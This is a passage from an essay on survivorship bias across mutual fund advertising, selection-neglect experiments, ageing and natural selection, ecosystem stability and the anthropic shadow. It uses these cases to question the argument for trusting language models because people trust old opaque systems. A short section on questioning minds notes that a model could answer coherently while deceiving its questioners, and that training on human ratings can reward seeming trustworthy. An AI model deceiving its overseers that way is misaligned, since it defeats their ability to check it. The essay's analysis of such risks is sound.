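An investment company may run dozens of mutual funds, which pool investors' money, and advertise only those that have done well. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and 100th percentile for performance. The paper then tested whether people take this selection into account.

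*Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015) describes experiments in which participants saw an advertisement for two funds from an invented company, both of which had beaten the S&P 500 share index by several percentage points a year. One version said these were the company's only funds, while another didn't say how many it had. Participants thought equally well of the company in both cases and were equally willing to invest in a new fund it was launching.

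The number of funds should have mattered a great deal. If one fund in five does this well by luck, the chance that both of a company's two funds do so is 4%, but the chance that at least two out of thirty do is about 99%. Koehler and Mercer found that financial professionals made the same mistake as novices unless the advertisement made it clear that the funds had been selected.

Another experiment used Fidelity, a large and well-known investment company. All but one of the participants agreed that Fidelity probably advertised funds with better-than-average records, and 77% said in their own words that it advertised its best. Yet people who saw only the advertisement expected more from a new Fidelity fund than people who also read that the company ran 30 funds of that type. Knowing that Fidelity chose which funds to advertise did little to temper people's expectations unless they were also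 told how many funds it ran.

These investors were using selected successes to judge something new, as people do when they argue that we can trust language models because we trust our livers. The investors had a better reason to do so, because a company's funds share its staff and methods. Two good funds might therefore show that the company is good at picking shares.

People make similar mistakes about products. Taha reports an experiment for the US Federal Trade Commission in which participants read a weight-loss advertisement with testimonials from people who claimed to have lost 48 to 72 pounds. Of these participants, 39% believed that new users could expect to lose at least 40 pounds.

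A general warning, such as "old systems are survivors," may not change many minds. American fund advertisements must state that past performance does not guarantee future results. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) found that investors understood this statement but still preferred funds with longer runs of rising returns. A more strongly worded warning worked better. The study was about belief in winning streaks, which is a different mistake, so it is only indirect evidence about survivorship bias.

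### People who know how the sample was chosen

The investors had to guess how the company chose its advertisements. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants at the University of Bonn the exact rule that determined which numbers they would see. In each task, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more for a better estimate of their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it also showed numbers from the other side. Participants had to answer questions about the rules correctly before they could start.

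In one task, the first number was 150, so most people guessed that the average was above 100. The computer then showed them 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, which made them 70 on average, so the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

Someone who ignored the hidden numbers would have answered 130, the average of the four on the screen. The median answer was 120. In a comparison group, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each hidden number, and the median answer was 110.

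Enke measured this neglect with a number χ, where

estimate = (1 − χ) × best estimate + χ × average of the visible numbers.

A χ of 0 means a person has correctly allowed for the hidden numbers, and a χ of 1 means the person has ignored them. Over eight tasks, χ was 0.4 to 0.6 higher among the 74 people with hidden numbers than among the 38 in the comparison group. Enke later repeated the experiment with 75 new people, whose median χ was 0.5.

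These averages combine two different ways of answering. About half of the participants used a consistent method, and 87% of those either got the answer exactly right or ignored the hidden numbers completely. People who had already done six tasks and seen the correct answers did no better. The arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle, since almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked directly for the average of numbers known to be above 100, or below it.

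He concluded that many people hadn't thought of the hidden numbers. When he added a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown, the median χ fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3. People also ignored hidden numbers when the computer had chosen at random which ones to hide. So the problem may be more that people don't think about what is off the screen than that they misunderstand selection.

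Allowing for failed ecosystems or institutions is much harder. Enke's participants knew that there were six numbers and what the hidden ones could be. A person who remembers that many old institutions failed usually doesn't know how many failed, or how many did harm before they disappeared. As Taha points out about advertisements, people can know that a sample is biased without knowing how far to correct for it. A reminder about the missing systems might make people less confident, but they can't work out the right answer from it.

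*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found the same neglect in an investment game where people could learn from other players' results. It was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. That makes sense, because skilled investors turn down bad projects, which leave no results to see. By the same logic, a strict filter should mislead people more than a lax one about things that haven't been through it.

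This evidence suggests that many readers of the reassuring argument won't think of the missing cases by themselves. It doesn't show that a particular writer who cites the liver has forgotten the failures, since plenty of Enke's participants allowed for the hidden numbers without any hint. Researchers could test whether readers overlook the missing cases by describing ten opaque systems that people have relied on for centuries, telling only half the participants how many similar systems failed, and asking everyone about a new one.

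### Failures that make the news

The sample can also be biased in the other direction, because dramatic failures get reported much more often than uneventful successes. Enke notes that newspapers cover terrorist attacks but rarely run a headline saying there was no attack today. Taha cites work showing that people overestimate the risk of plane crashes because heavy coverage makes examples easy to recall. Similarly, a model is probably more likely to make the news for giving one patient dangerous advice than for giving sound advice all year.

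The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely harmful cases are to be reported:

odds of harm among reported cases = odds of harm among all cases × (share of harmful cases reported / share of harmless cases reported).

Suppose 1% of 10,000 opaque systems do serious harm, and the press reports 90% of the harmful ones but only one in a thousand of the others. Readers will hear of 90 harmful systems and about 10 harmless ones. If they treat these as a fair sample, they will estimate the rate of serious harm at 90%, when it is 1%.

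The same formula describes survivors if we replace "reported" with "still here". This is why nearly all the oldest systems in the earlier worked example were sturdy.

So neither a list of disasters nor a list of trusted old systems can show whether opaque systems are usually dangerous or usually safe. Combining the lists doesn't help, because there is no reason for the two distortions to be the same size. The proportion of disasters on the combined list would also depend mainly on who compiled it.

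Press reports can also understate harm. Suppose an opaque credit-scoring system wrongly rejects a few applicants in every hundred. Nothing crashes, and the applicants can't follow the system's steps well enough to know they were treated unfairly. The news covers sudden, visible failures, so nobody can tell from the news alone whether the total is higher or lower than it seems. Aviation uses a better method and counts accidents against the number of flights.

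Still, one well-documented disaster proves that a certain kind of harm is possible. If investigators find the cause, they may also learn a good deal about other systems built the same way.

### Preferring the old when inspection is impossible

Most people can't inspect a bridge or a medicine before using it, so they could reasonably say that choosing the older one is the best they can do. Defenders of tradition say much the same about old institutions. In the worked example, someone who knew only the systems' ages could cut the risk of failure in the next year from 4.5% to 0.37% by choosing a 100-year-old system over a new one. If every system had the same risk, choosing the older one wouldn't make them any safer, but it would do no harm unless the new system was better in some other way.

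The rule works if the filter conditions hold and there is no better information. Acupuncture is a doubtful case. Many complaints get better without treatment, and patients may credit whatever they tried last, so a useless remedy can stay popular for centuries. A good clinical trial would show more about whether acupuncture works than its age does. The people tasting chocolate didn't need the rule, because they could judge the taste themselves.

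Eidelman and his colleagues warned that longevity "may confer legitimacy on otherwise undesirable practices, such as torture." A practice like that can last because the people it harms have no power to end it.

Even where the rule is sound, it favors old systems over new ones, which is nearly the opposite of what would support the reassuring argument. But if everyone followed the rule strictly, no new system could build up a record, even one that would have turned out better than the old ones.

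## Bodies and human minds

The human body is probably the best example for the reassuring argument. It usually works for decades, and a newborn inherits the track record of every earlier generation. The body clearly meets two of the four conditions for treating survival as evidence that a system is benign. Bodies differ in ways that children inherit, and bodies that fail early leave no descendants. It is less clear that selection removed the failures people care about most, or that people still live in the conditions under which selection happened.

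### Selection over generations and before birth

Everyone alive descends only from people who lived long enough to have a child. Defects that killed children or left adults sterile usually disappeared with the people who had them. Selection acts much more slowly on smaller differences. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) reports that a mutation that raises reproductive success by 10% takes about 2,300 years to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, while one that raises it by only 0.1% takes about 230,000 years.

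Many human embryos also die before birth in every generation. Jarvis (2017) concluded in *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* that about 40 to 60% of embryos die between fertilisation and birth under natural conditions. Published estimates ranged from 46% to 90%, and he considered those of 70% or more exaggerated. If 90% of embryos died, a woman would have at most a 10% chance of starting a successful pregnancy in each menstrual cycle, but the observed chance is about 20 to 30%.

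Most of the uncertainty concerns the first week. An embryo produces a detectable hormone only when it begins to implant in the womb, six or seven days after fertilisation. According to *In Vitro Culture of Mammalian Embryos*, about two-thirds of the pregnancies that this hormone reveals end in a live birth. Jarvis, Austriaco and Condic (2020), in *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction*, put the loss before implantation at 10 to 40%. The share of fertilised eggs that survive to birth would then be between

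0.6 × 2/3 = 40% and 0.9 × 2/3 = 60%.

Nobody can yet measure the first week's loss directly, and some speculative estimates go as high as 70%.

Some of the highest estimates of embryo loss rest on weak evidence. A hypothesis published in *The Lancet* in 1975 put the loss at 78%, based partly on guesses about how often married couples had unprotected sex. When Jarvis changed the guesses by a quarter or less, the estimate ranged from 22% to 92%. In 2002 an English judge stated that fewer than 15% of fertilised eggs result in a birth, but Jarvis and colleagues traced his figures to laboratory work and fertility treatment.

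These deaths are partly a filter, since many of the embryos that miscarry early have the wrong number of chromosomes. So each newborn has passed a test itself, in addition to belonging to a species with a long record of survival. But about half of newly formed human bodies fail before birth, even after hundreds of thousands of years of selection. Because of survivorship bias, someone who judged them by the people he meets would think that nearly all of them work.

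### What selection rewards

Selection favours bodies that reproduce. It favours comfort and long life only as far as they help people reproduce, and they help less as people get older.

The biologist Peter Medawar explained why in a lecture published in 1952 and reprinted in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*. He imagined a laboratory with 1,000 test tubes that never deteriorate, though 10% of them break by accident each month. If the tubes also reproduce at 10% a month, their number stays the same. Young tubes outnumber old ones only because they have had fewer chances to break.

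Medawar then supposed that an inherited defect makes every tube fall to pieces at a certain age. If that age is one month, the defect is a catastrophe. If it is one year, only about a quarter of the tubes last long enough to be affected, and the tubes as a group have already produced most of their offspring. If it is five years, the defect hardly matters, because fewer than one tube in 500 lasts that long.

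A late defect can even spread if it comes with an early benefit. Medawar compared the original tubes with others that reproduce at 11% a month but all burst at the age of two years. An original tube leaves one offspring on average, while a tube of the bursting kind leaves

0.11 × (1 − 0.9^24) / 0.1 ≈ 1.01.

The bursting tubes therefore increase faster than the ones that could have lasted indefinitely.

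In *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, Williams (1957) based a theory of ageing on this kind of trade. He imagined a gene that helps harden a child's bones and later hardens the adult's arteries. The gene could spread because its benefit comes before nearly all of a person's reproduction. Selection would then favour other genes that reduced the damage to the arteries, but this selection would weaken as the damage shrank and would probably never remove all of it.

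Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, put the idea into mathematics. In the version given by Giaimo (2021), in *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, a small increase in the death rate at age a changes a population's growth rate r in proportion to

−(1/T) ∫ l(x) b(x) e^(−rx) dx, taken over all ages x from a upwards.

Here l(x) is the share of people still alive at age x, b(x) is their birth rate at that age, and T is the length of a generation. The integral adds up the births still to come, so it shrinks as a rises and reaches zero after the last birth. In reality, selection continues after the last birth, because parents and grandparents who look after children affect how many survive. Giaimo notes that some other measures of the force of selection do not always fall with age.

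Cancer fits this pattern. *Cancer as a disease of old age* reports that only 1.7% of cancer deaths in the United States occur before age 40, and that 90% of diagnoses are in people over 50. It attributes this to selection, which strongly favoured defences that worked while people had and raised children. Mutations also build up with time, so cancer would probably be more common in old people even without this selection. But selection helps explain why the defences of a body with some 40 trillion cells usually hold for forty or fifty years and then fail more often.

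Medawar similarly pointed out that some mouse tumours appear at ages wild mice almost never reach, so people discovered them only by keeping mice in safety. Observing generations of wild mice could not have revealed these tumours, because something else nearly always killed the animals first.

Some genetic evidence suggests that this trade-off occurs in people. Long and Zhang (2023), in *Evidence for the role of selection for reproductively advantageous alleles*, studied 276,406 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database. They gave each person a score for genetic variants associated with having a first child early. Of the third with the highest scores, 80.0% survived to age 76, compared with 83.9% of the third with the lowest. Of 583 variants linked to reproduction, 98 had opposite effects on reproduction and survival, while 25 helped or harmed both.

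The difference of four percentage points is modest, and the study shows a correlation. In *Response to genes that improved fitness also cost modern humans*, Austad and Hoffman (2019) had already cautioned that human studies of this kind cannot establish causation. They thought experiments that change a single gene in laboratory animals provided much stronger evidence for Williams's theory.

The long history of human bodies is therefore good evidence that a young adult's body will keep working for some years, but poor evidence about how the same body will work at eighty. People know about that mainly from data on how earlier eighty-year-olds fared.

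### Appetite where food is plentiful

A body can also fail in youth if its surroundings change. Where food is scarce and unreliable, a person who craves rich food and stores the energy as fat is somewhat protected against lean times. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that people in wealthy countries still have this appetite, although obesity and diabetes are now greater risks for them than going hungry.

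The human body responds to sugar much as it did when sugar was hard to get. That response once kept people alive and now makes some of them ill, though nothing in the body has broken. The appetite's long track record came from times when food was scarce, so nobody could have learned from it what the same appetite would do when food was plentiful.

Selection is unlikely to correct the problem soon. Even a mutation with a 10% advantage would take 2,300 years to spread through half the population. Diabetes also often develops after people have had children, which reduces the advantage of avoiding it.

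### When to leave the body alone

Bostrom and Sandberg used the limits of natural selection to devise a rule for deciding when to interfere with a body that nobody fully understands. Anyone who wants to improve the body should first ask why the improvement has not already evolved. They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge and give three kinds of answer.

The tradeoffs behind a trait can change after it evolves, as they have for appetite. Fast blood clotting, for example, used to save many wounded people, but wounds are now rarer, so the added risk of heart disease matters more.

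People may also want something that selection did not reward, which Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance. Contraception works against reproduction, but many people are very glad to have it. Many are also glad of relief from anxiety and jealousy, emotions that may have helped their ancestors reproduce while making them miserable.

Finally, selection may have been unable to produce the better design. A person without an appendix cannot get appendicitis, but selection works by small steps, and a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily than a large one. Selection may therefore have been unable to remove the organ, even if people would be better off without it. The sickle-cell gene shows a different limit. One copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Selection keeps the gene common where malaria is common, although a child of two carriers has a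 25% chance of inheriting two copies.

If one of these answers fits a proposed change, the fact that people did not evolve that way is no longer a reason to expect the change to backfire. If none fits, or nobody knows whether one does, Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution. Stimulants that let people sleep less are a doubtful case. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less, but sleep has other functions that scientists do not understand well.

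The rule depends on having the right evolutionary explanation, and plausible explanations are easy to invent. Bostrom and Sandberg partly allow for this by treating conflicting explanations as a reason for uncertainty and offering the rule as a supplement to clinical trials. A lower appetite passes the challenge, for example, but losing weight also has risks, and only testing can show which methods are safe.

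Still, this is a sensible way to treat an opaque system that has been through a long selection process. It starts from the assumption that the existing design is sound, with criteria for when to drop that assumption.

### Questioning other people

People rely on each other's honesty and judgement as well as on their own organs. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the geneticist Simon Myers start from the same comparison as Pande and explain how people trust minds they cannot inspect. People ask for reasons, ask what would change the answer, and notice when it contradicts what the person said yesterday. Chater and Myers suggest questioning AI systems in the same way for as long as the systems are in use.

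"Survivorship Bias Among the Opaque Systems People Trust" grants that the comparison between human minds and language models has limits, much as Hill argued, because people share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body. When a person explains a decision, listeners can assume the explanation reflects the real reasoning, at least imperfectly. A language model's explanation may have no reliable connection to the computation that produced its answer.

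Chater and Myers then play down this difference because people also invent reasons after the fact, as Zerilli and colleagues noted. Chater and Myers argue that questioning still works because people test the reasons they hear rather than simply accepting them.

That is a fair reply about stated reasons, but a shared architecture also helps the questioner judge how far to generalise from the answers. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things that lawyers do, because these abilities tend to go together in people. The examiners can ask only a few questions and rely on that pattern for everything else. A model's abilities and faults may go together in other ways, so the same answers from a model are weaker evidence about what the examiners did not ask.

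A clever liar, whether human or machine, is a problem for this method. Chater and Myers acknowledge that a system could answer questions coherently and still be trying to deceive its questioners. They also accept that studying a model's internal workings matters a great deal for safety.

### Long experience of people

In a talk in Beijing, *AI and the Paradox of Trust* (Harari, 2025), the historian Yuval Noah Harari made the case for treating people differently. He describes asking leaders of AI development why they move so fast despite the risks. Almost all reply that they cannot trust their human competitors to slow down. When he then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AIs they are building, the same people say yes.

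Harari finds this paradoxical because people have thousands of years of experience with human beings and almost none with AIs. They know about the human craving for power and the forces that keep it in check. Their experience with AIs has grown since he spoke in March 2025, but it is still tiny by comparison.

The human record is valuable because it is long and because it includes many tyrants, traitors and swindlers. People's knowledge of human motives therefore does not come only from those who turned out well. The record is far from complete, but it suffers less from survivorship bias than a list of admired institutions does.

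Some people add that humans evolved to read signs of deceit in one another. Many liars get nervous and struggle to act normally, and a listener may sense this without being able to say how. A model need not show these signs. Developers also train models on human judgements of their answers, which can reward a model for seeming trustworthy whether or not it is.

The claim about evolved cues is easy to overstate. In laboratory tests, people do only slightly better than chance at telling whether a stranger is lying. They probably do better with friends and relatives, whose usual behaviour they know. But if the cues are weak even between humans, losing them matters less than it first seems. The greater danger is that people will interpret a model's calm and friendly manner as they would a person's.

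### The harm that people do

Human minds have also planned wars and massacres, so it may seem odd to call them the safer kind of opaque system. If people trust minds with that record, perhaps they should not demand more of a model.

The objection is right that selection did not test human minds for harmlessness to strangers. Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate this by asking why people did not evolve to be more compassionate. More compassionate people might have been less able to threaten revenge, and might have spared enemies who later returned to defeat them. They also mention a suggestion that sociopathy persisted because cheating benefits the cheater as long as most other people do not cheat. A mind can therefore come from a very long line of successful ancestors and still be dangerous to other people.

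But people seldom trust each other because of that ancestry alone. A bank lets a cashier handle money and then counts the till. Voters give a president an army but expect courts and a legislature to restrain him. Harari says that a hundred thousand years ago people lived in bands of a few dozen and could not trust anyone outside them, while strangers now grow each other's food and invent each other's medicines. Human brains have probably changed too little since then to explain this, so most of the difference must come from what people have built since, including the auditors and courts that Schliesser described.

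These checks sometimes fail terribly, and Harari admits that people are far from having solved the problem of trusting one another. When the checks work, they often depend on ordinary human limits. The threat of prison deters people who want to stay free. A dictator needs thousands of soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order or warn a victim. Punishment may not deter a model, and copies of it could do the work of the soldiers and clerks. People who cite human minds to justify trusting a model would therefore need to show that some checks work on the model too.

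## Ecosystems and the biosphere

Even ecologists often cannot trace how a wetland cleans water. A community of 100 species has 9,900 possible effects of one species on another. Akjouj et al. (2024), in *Complex systems in ecology*, note that estimating them all is often overwhelming, so theorists assign them random values and work out how such a community would behave. The most famous result from this method implies that large ecosystems should be very rare.

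### May's criterion

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, asked whether a large ecosystem would be stable if its species affected each other at random. By "stable" he meant that populations return to their usual levels after a small disturbance. He assumed that every species would recover at the same speed if left to itself, and that each effect of one species on another was as likely to help as to harm. A large system of this kind is almost certain to be unstable if

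σ√(SC) > 1.

S is the number of species. C, the connectance, is the probability that one species directly affects another. σ is the standard deviation of the effects, which measures how strong they typically are compared with a species' own tendency to recover.

With 100 species and a connectance of 0.1, √(SC) is about 3.16, so σ must stay below about 0.32. With 1,000 species and the same connectance, σ must stay below 0.1.

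The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. About SC other species directly affect each one. Some increase its numbers and others reduce them, so their combined effect grows only with √(SC). The system becomes unstable when that effect exceeds the species' own tendency to recover.

Yet rainforests and coral reefs contain thousands of species and have lasted a very long time. The obvious explanation is that real ecosystems are not random, and May pointed out that the arrangement of links between species affects stability. In one of his examples, a random community of 12 species with a connectance of 15% had almost no chance of being stable. When the same number of links joined species only within three separate groups of four, the chance was 35%.

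Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, examined 116 food webs from seas, fresh water and land. May's measure of complexity, σ√(SC), accounted for only 4% of the variation in their stability, whereas in his random systems more complexity means less stability. Most links in the real webs were weak and a few were very strong. When the researchers redrew the link strengths from a bell curve with the same spread, complexity accounted for 64% of the variation, and the more complex webs were less stable, as May predicted.

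The effects also came in pairs, because a predator's gain is its prey's loss. If ρ is the correlation between the two effects in each pair, and the effects average out to zero, the condition for instability becomes

σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) > 1.

With ρ at −0.5, the 100 species in the example can tolerate a σ of up to 0.63, twice as much as before.

These 116 webs are partly models themselves, because the researchers built them from figures on diets and biomass using a method that assumes each population's inflows and outflows balance. They also include only webs that still existed to be sampled. The comparison shows which features surviving food webs have and random ones lack, but not how the survivors came to have them.

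### The configurations that disappeared

*Selection on stability across ecological scales* (Borrelli, Allesina and colleagues, 2015) proposes that species come together in many configurations, but ecologists mostly find the ones that could last because the unstable ones soon lose members or collapse.

In the simplest example, two predators share a food source and one also eats the other, as when a large spider eats flies and a small spider that also eats flies. If the spiders are equally good at catching flies, the small one will probably die out, since its competitor is also its predator. It will die out even faster if the large spider is better at catching flies or hunts it especially hard. All three species are likely to persist only if the small spider is the better fly-catcher, although other food or different death rates can sometimes allow them to persist in the other arrangements.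 An ecologist who surveyed such trios would therefore find that the small spider was usually the better fly-catcher, even if all four arrangements had arisen equally often.

The same reasoning implies that predators with both a high attack rate and a long handling time should be rare. Attack rate is how quickly a predator finds and catches prey, and handling time is how long it needs to deal with each catch. When both are high, they tend to produce violent swings in both populations. The prey multiply, the predators multiply after them and eat too many, and then both crash. A population that keeps falling to low numbers will sooner or later die out by bad luck.

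Borrelli and colleagues report supporting evidence from 57 feeding experiments and from 181 interactions between two kinds of predatory whelk and their prey. In both datasets, high attack rates went with short handling times, and long handling times with low attack rates. This does not show that the missing combinations ever existed and died out. Small prey may be both easy to catch and quick to eat. Ordinary natural selection on each species also affects both measures, and Borrelli and colleagues leave separating the two processes to future work.

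The sample of known ecosystems is "length biased" because most observations come from a single moment, and a long-lasting ecosystem is more likely to exist at that moment. If two kinds of ecosystem arise equally often, and one lasts 1,000 years and the other ten, then 99% of those that exist on a given day will be the longer-lasting kind. To measure this selection, ecologists would have to watch fixed places for a long time and record the short-lived ecosystems as well.

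Borrelli and colleagues describe peck-by-peck records of hens forming a pecking order. Sometimes hen A attacked B, B attacked C and C attacked A, but these circular arrangements soon broke up. Orderly ones, in which A attacked both of the others and B attacked C, lasted more than 20 times as long on average. Someone who saw only established flocks might try to explain each hen's rank by her traits, although much of the order arose because the circular arrangements didn't last.

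The case is weaker for ecosystems. The most common three-species patterns in 50 real food webs are also the most likely to be stable in models, as the theory predicts. But food webs grow as new species arrive, and the order of arrival, or limits on which species can reach the place, could produce the same patterns even if no unstable web ever collapsed.

The predictions also depend on how modellers describe the dynamics and which kind of stability they measure. In many networks of plants and pollinators, the specialists visit a subset of the plants that the generalists visit, a pattern called nestedness. Borrelli and colleagues cite how common nestedness is as support for their theory, because it widens the range of conditions under which all the species can coexist. According to *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, however, nestedness makes these networks less likely to recover from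 a small disturbance. The paper also reports that predator–prey networks are less stable when most of their links are weak, whereas Jacquet and colleagues found weak links to be the strongest stabilizing feature in their data. Unstable ecosystems probably disappear more often than stable ones, but it is much less clear which features of today's ecosystems result from their disappearance.

### Selection without offspring

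Lenton, Kohler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Survival of the Systems* that selection can act on whole ecosystems even though ecosystems don't reproduce. Biologists have long doubted that it could, since a wetland, unlike an organism, leaves no descendants. But if systems differ in how long they last and how far they spread, the kinds that last longer and spread further will come to dominate. A system that survives longer also has more time to acquire other features that help it survive.

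On their account, a feedback cycle persists more than a list of species does. *Sphagnum* mosses sustain a peat bog by making the soil wet and acid, which keeps out trees that would shade them. Grasses burn easily, and fire kills young trees, which leaves more room for grass. Grasslands have spread over about a third of the world's productive land in the last 35 million years or so. Different species can fill the same role. The savannahs of Africa, South America, India and Australia work in much the same way with largely different plants and animals.

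Selection of this sort can also work on a single system over time. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described a machine that rewired itself at random whenever it left a tolerable range, and stopped changing once it found an arrangement that stayed within that range. Lenton and colleagues think ecosystems can find stability in a similar way, but they don't have to start from nothing after each failure, because the surviving species keep their genes.

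They acknowledge that these ideas still need formal models and tests. One test they propose is to assemble communities of microbes in the laboratory, some that recycle nutrients and some that don't, and see which last longer.

If Lenton and colleagues are right, ecosystems have passed a filter, but a weaker one than bodies have. An ecosystem goes through one arrangement at a time in the same place, which is much slower than selection among the millions of variants a reproducing species produces at once. New ecosystems also resemble old ones much less closely than children resemble their parents. A newly dug wetland shares some feedback cycles with old wetlands, but its mix of species, soil and water may be unlike any of theirs. The record of old wetlands is therefore weaker evidence about a new one than parents' survival is about their children, so the owners of a new wetland have good reason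 to test its water quality.

### A planet that stayed habitable

Ecologists can watch some wetlands fail, but nobody could have seen Earth's biosphere fail early on, because people would never have existed. Earth has stayed warm enough for liquid water and cool enough for life for three or four billion years, while the sun grew about 30% brighter. Most Earth scientists credit stabilizing feedbacks, such as the weathering of rock, which may remove carbon dioxide from the air faster when the climate is warm. The other possible explanation is luck. If there are billions of planets and a few stay habitable by chance, any observers will find themselves on one of those few.

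In *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, Tyrrell (2020) tested how much each explanation could account for. He generated 100,000 imaginary planets and gave each a random set of climate feedbacks, as likely to destabilize its temperature as to steady it. He ran each planet 100 times, with a new random starting temperature and new random shocks each time. A run succeeded if the planet stayed between −10 and 60 °C for three billion years. The shocks represented events such as eruptions and asteroid impacts, and a run typically included about 12,000 small ones, 220 medium ones and two or three large ones. A slow push towards warming or cooling represented changes such as the brightening of a star.

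Only 8,710 of the simulated planets stayed habitable in even one run, and only one did so in every run. Most of the 8,710 succeeded in fewer than ten runs, according to The Conversation's *Earth has stayed habitable for billions of years*. Luck alone was not enough in a separate test, where a planet with no feedbacks failed in all 1,000 runs and one with ideal feedbacks always succeeded.

Across all ten million runs, the success rate was 1.45%. But among planets that succeeded on their first run, the chance of succeeding on a second was 39%. Surviving once was therefore strong evidence that a planet had helpful feedbacks, though far from a guarantee. Using 39% as the chance for a newly formed planet would have overestimated it by a factor of about 27.

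These figures describe Tyrrell's model and are not odds for Earth. The model has a single variable, temperature, and he had to guess how strong feedbacks on other planets might be. When he varied his assumptions in 37 ways, the success rates changed a great deal, but the outcome always depended on both feedbacks and luck. Each run also starts afresh, so a second run does not represent the next three billion years.

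Specialists had largely overlooked the role of selection. In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, Tyrrell recalls that a meeting of mainly Earth scientists dismissed his suggestion that chance might have been involved. Noah Planavsky of Yale University told Eos, a science news magazine, that his field hadn't tried to think meaningfully about it.

### The anthropic shadow

If observers can exist only where no catastrophe has wiped them out, their history may make catastrophes look rarer than they are. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses its title as the term for the range of disasters that no observers could find in their own recent past.

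They illustrate it with a huge volcanic eruption. Let P be the probability that one occurs in a certain period, and Q the probability that humanity survives it. Given that people are here to look, the probability that they will find such an eruption in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. People who relied on histories like their own would put the risk at 9% when it was 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the historical record should give "no confidence" about events that would certainly kill everyone.

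They suggest using evidence from beyond Earth, which does not depend on Earth having survived so far. Astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes and estimate the danger from passing black holes by studying the galaxy. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had already used a similar method in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* for disasters that would destroy whole planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before many planets had been destroyed. Earth formed relatively late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

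In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) replied that the shadow makes essentially no difference to the estimate. He accepts that past eruptions will look rarer to survivors than they really are. But survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose people have lived through ten periods and find one eruption in their past. They initially think P is either 50% or 10% per period, with equal probability. Q is again 10%. The chance of surviving ten periods is 0.55^10, or about 0.25%, if P is 50%, and 0.91^10, or about 39%, if P is 10%. Survival alone favours the lower risk by about 154 to 1. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if P is 50%, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues emphasized. Together, survival and the single eruption favour the lower risk by about 40 to 1.

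Somebody who tossed a coin ten times and got one head would reach exactly the same odds between a 50% and a 10% chance of heads. The reason is that the probability of surviving n periods with k eruptions in a particular order is

P^k (1 − P)^(n−k) Q^k.

The last factor is the same for every value of P, so it cannot favour one value over another. Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched Earth and would have existed whatever happened there. She knows the same history as the Earthlings, and he argues that she should draw the same conclusion from it.

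Thomas's argument seems right about this example. It persuaded most of the people who discussed it on a forum where Rose (2024) had linked to it. One of them, Lukas Finnveden, worked out that a small shadow could remain under some theories of how observers should reason about their own existence, but he doubted that any significant shadow was real. Another commenter, trammell, pointed out that if people treat the past frequency of an event as its probability, a zero count makes them underestimate any risk. This applies even to events they would have survived. For example, someone who has never seen rain shouldn't conclude that rain is impossible.

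The reply does not justify conclusions about a whole class. Thomas himself grants that someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little or nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack. Likewise, Earth's long history is a reason to think Earth is hospitable, but trammell thought it would be confused to infer that other planets are too.

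*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.

They also tested whether they could have been misled because only a species that survives can study its own past. In most of their models, this bias was small. If the risk were high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and would look back on a short history. The bias became severe only if developing science required a long and nearly fixed amount of time, which they thought implausible. They did not extend this conclusion to nuclear war, engineered diseases or human-made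 climate change, since none of these threatened people's ancestors.

### Harmful members and new pressures

An ecosystem can last a long time and still do harm. A marsh can clean a town's water for centuries while breeding mosquitoes that give the townspeople malaria, and the mosquitoes may not make the marsh any less likely to persist. Some harmful relationships may even help an ecosystem persist. In the models behind *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, predator-prey links make a network more stable, while links in which both species benefit make it less stable. Predators that eat hares may therefore help stabilize the ecosystem the hares live in.

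New pressures can also end a long record suddenly. May's criterion covers only small disturbances, and a system that recovers from every small one may still collapse under a large one. Lenton and colleagues warn that local and global changes can tip some ecosystems into a different state, with irreversible loss of species. The feedbacks that maintained the old state may then maintain the new one. For example, once fire and grazing have turned a forest into grassland, they can prevent the trees from coming back.

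In the 1930s, drought struck the Great Plains of the United States after farmers had ploughed up much of the grass. The bare soil blew away in huge dust storms, and the damaged land made the drought worse. The disaster became known as the Dust Bowl. The plains had survived many earlier droughts, but the grass was still holding the soil in place then.

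## Long-lived institutions and traditions

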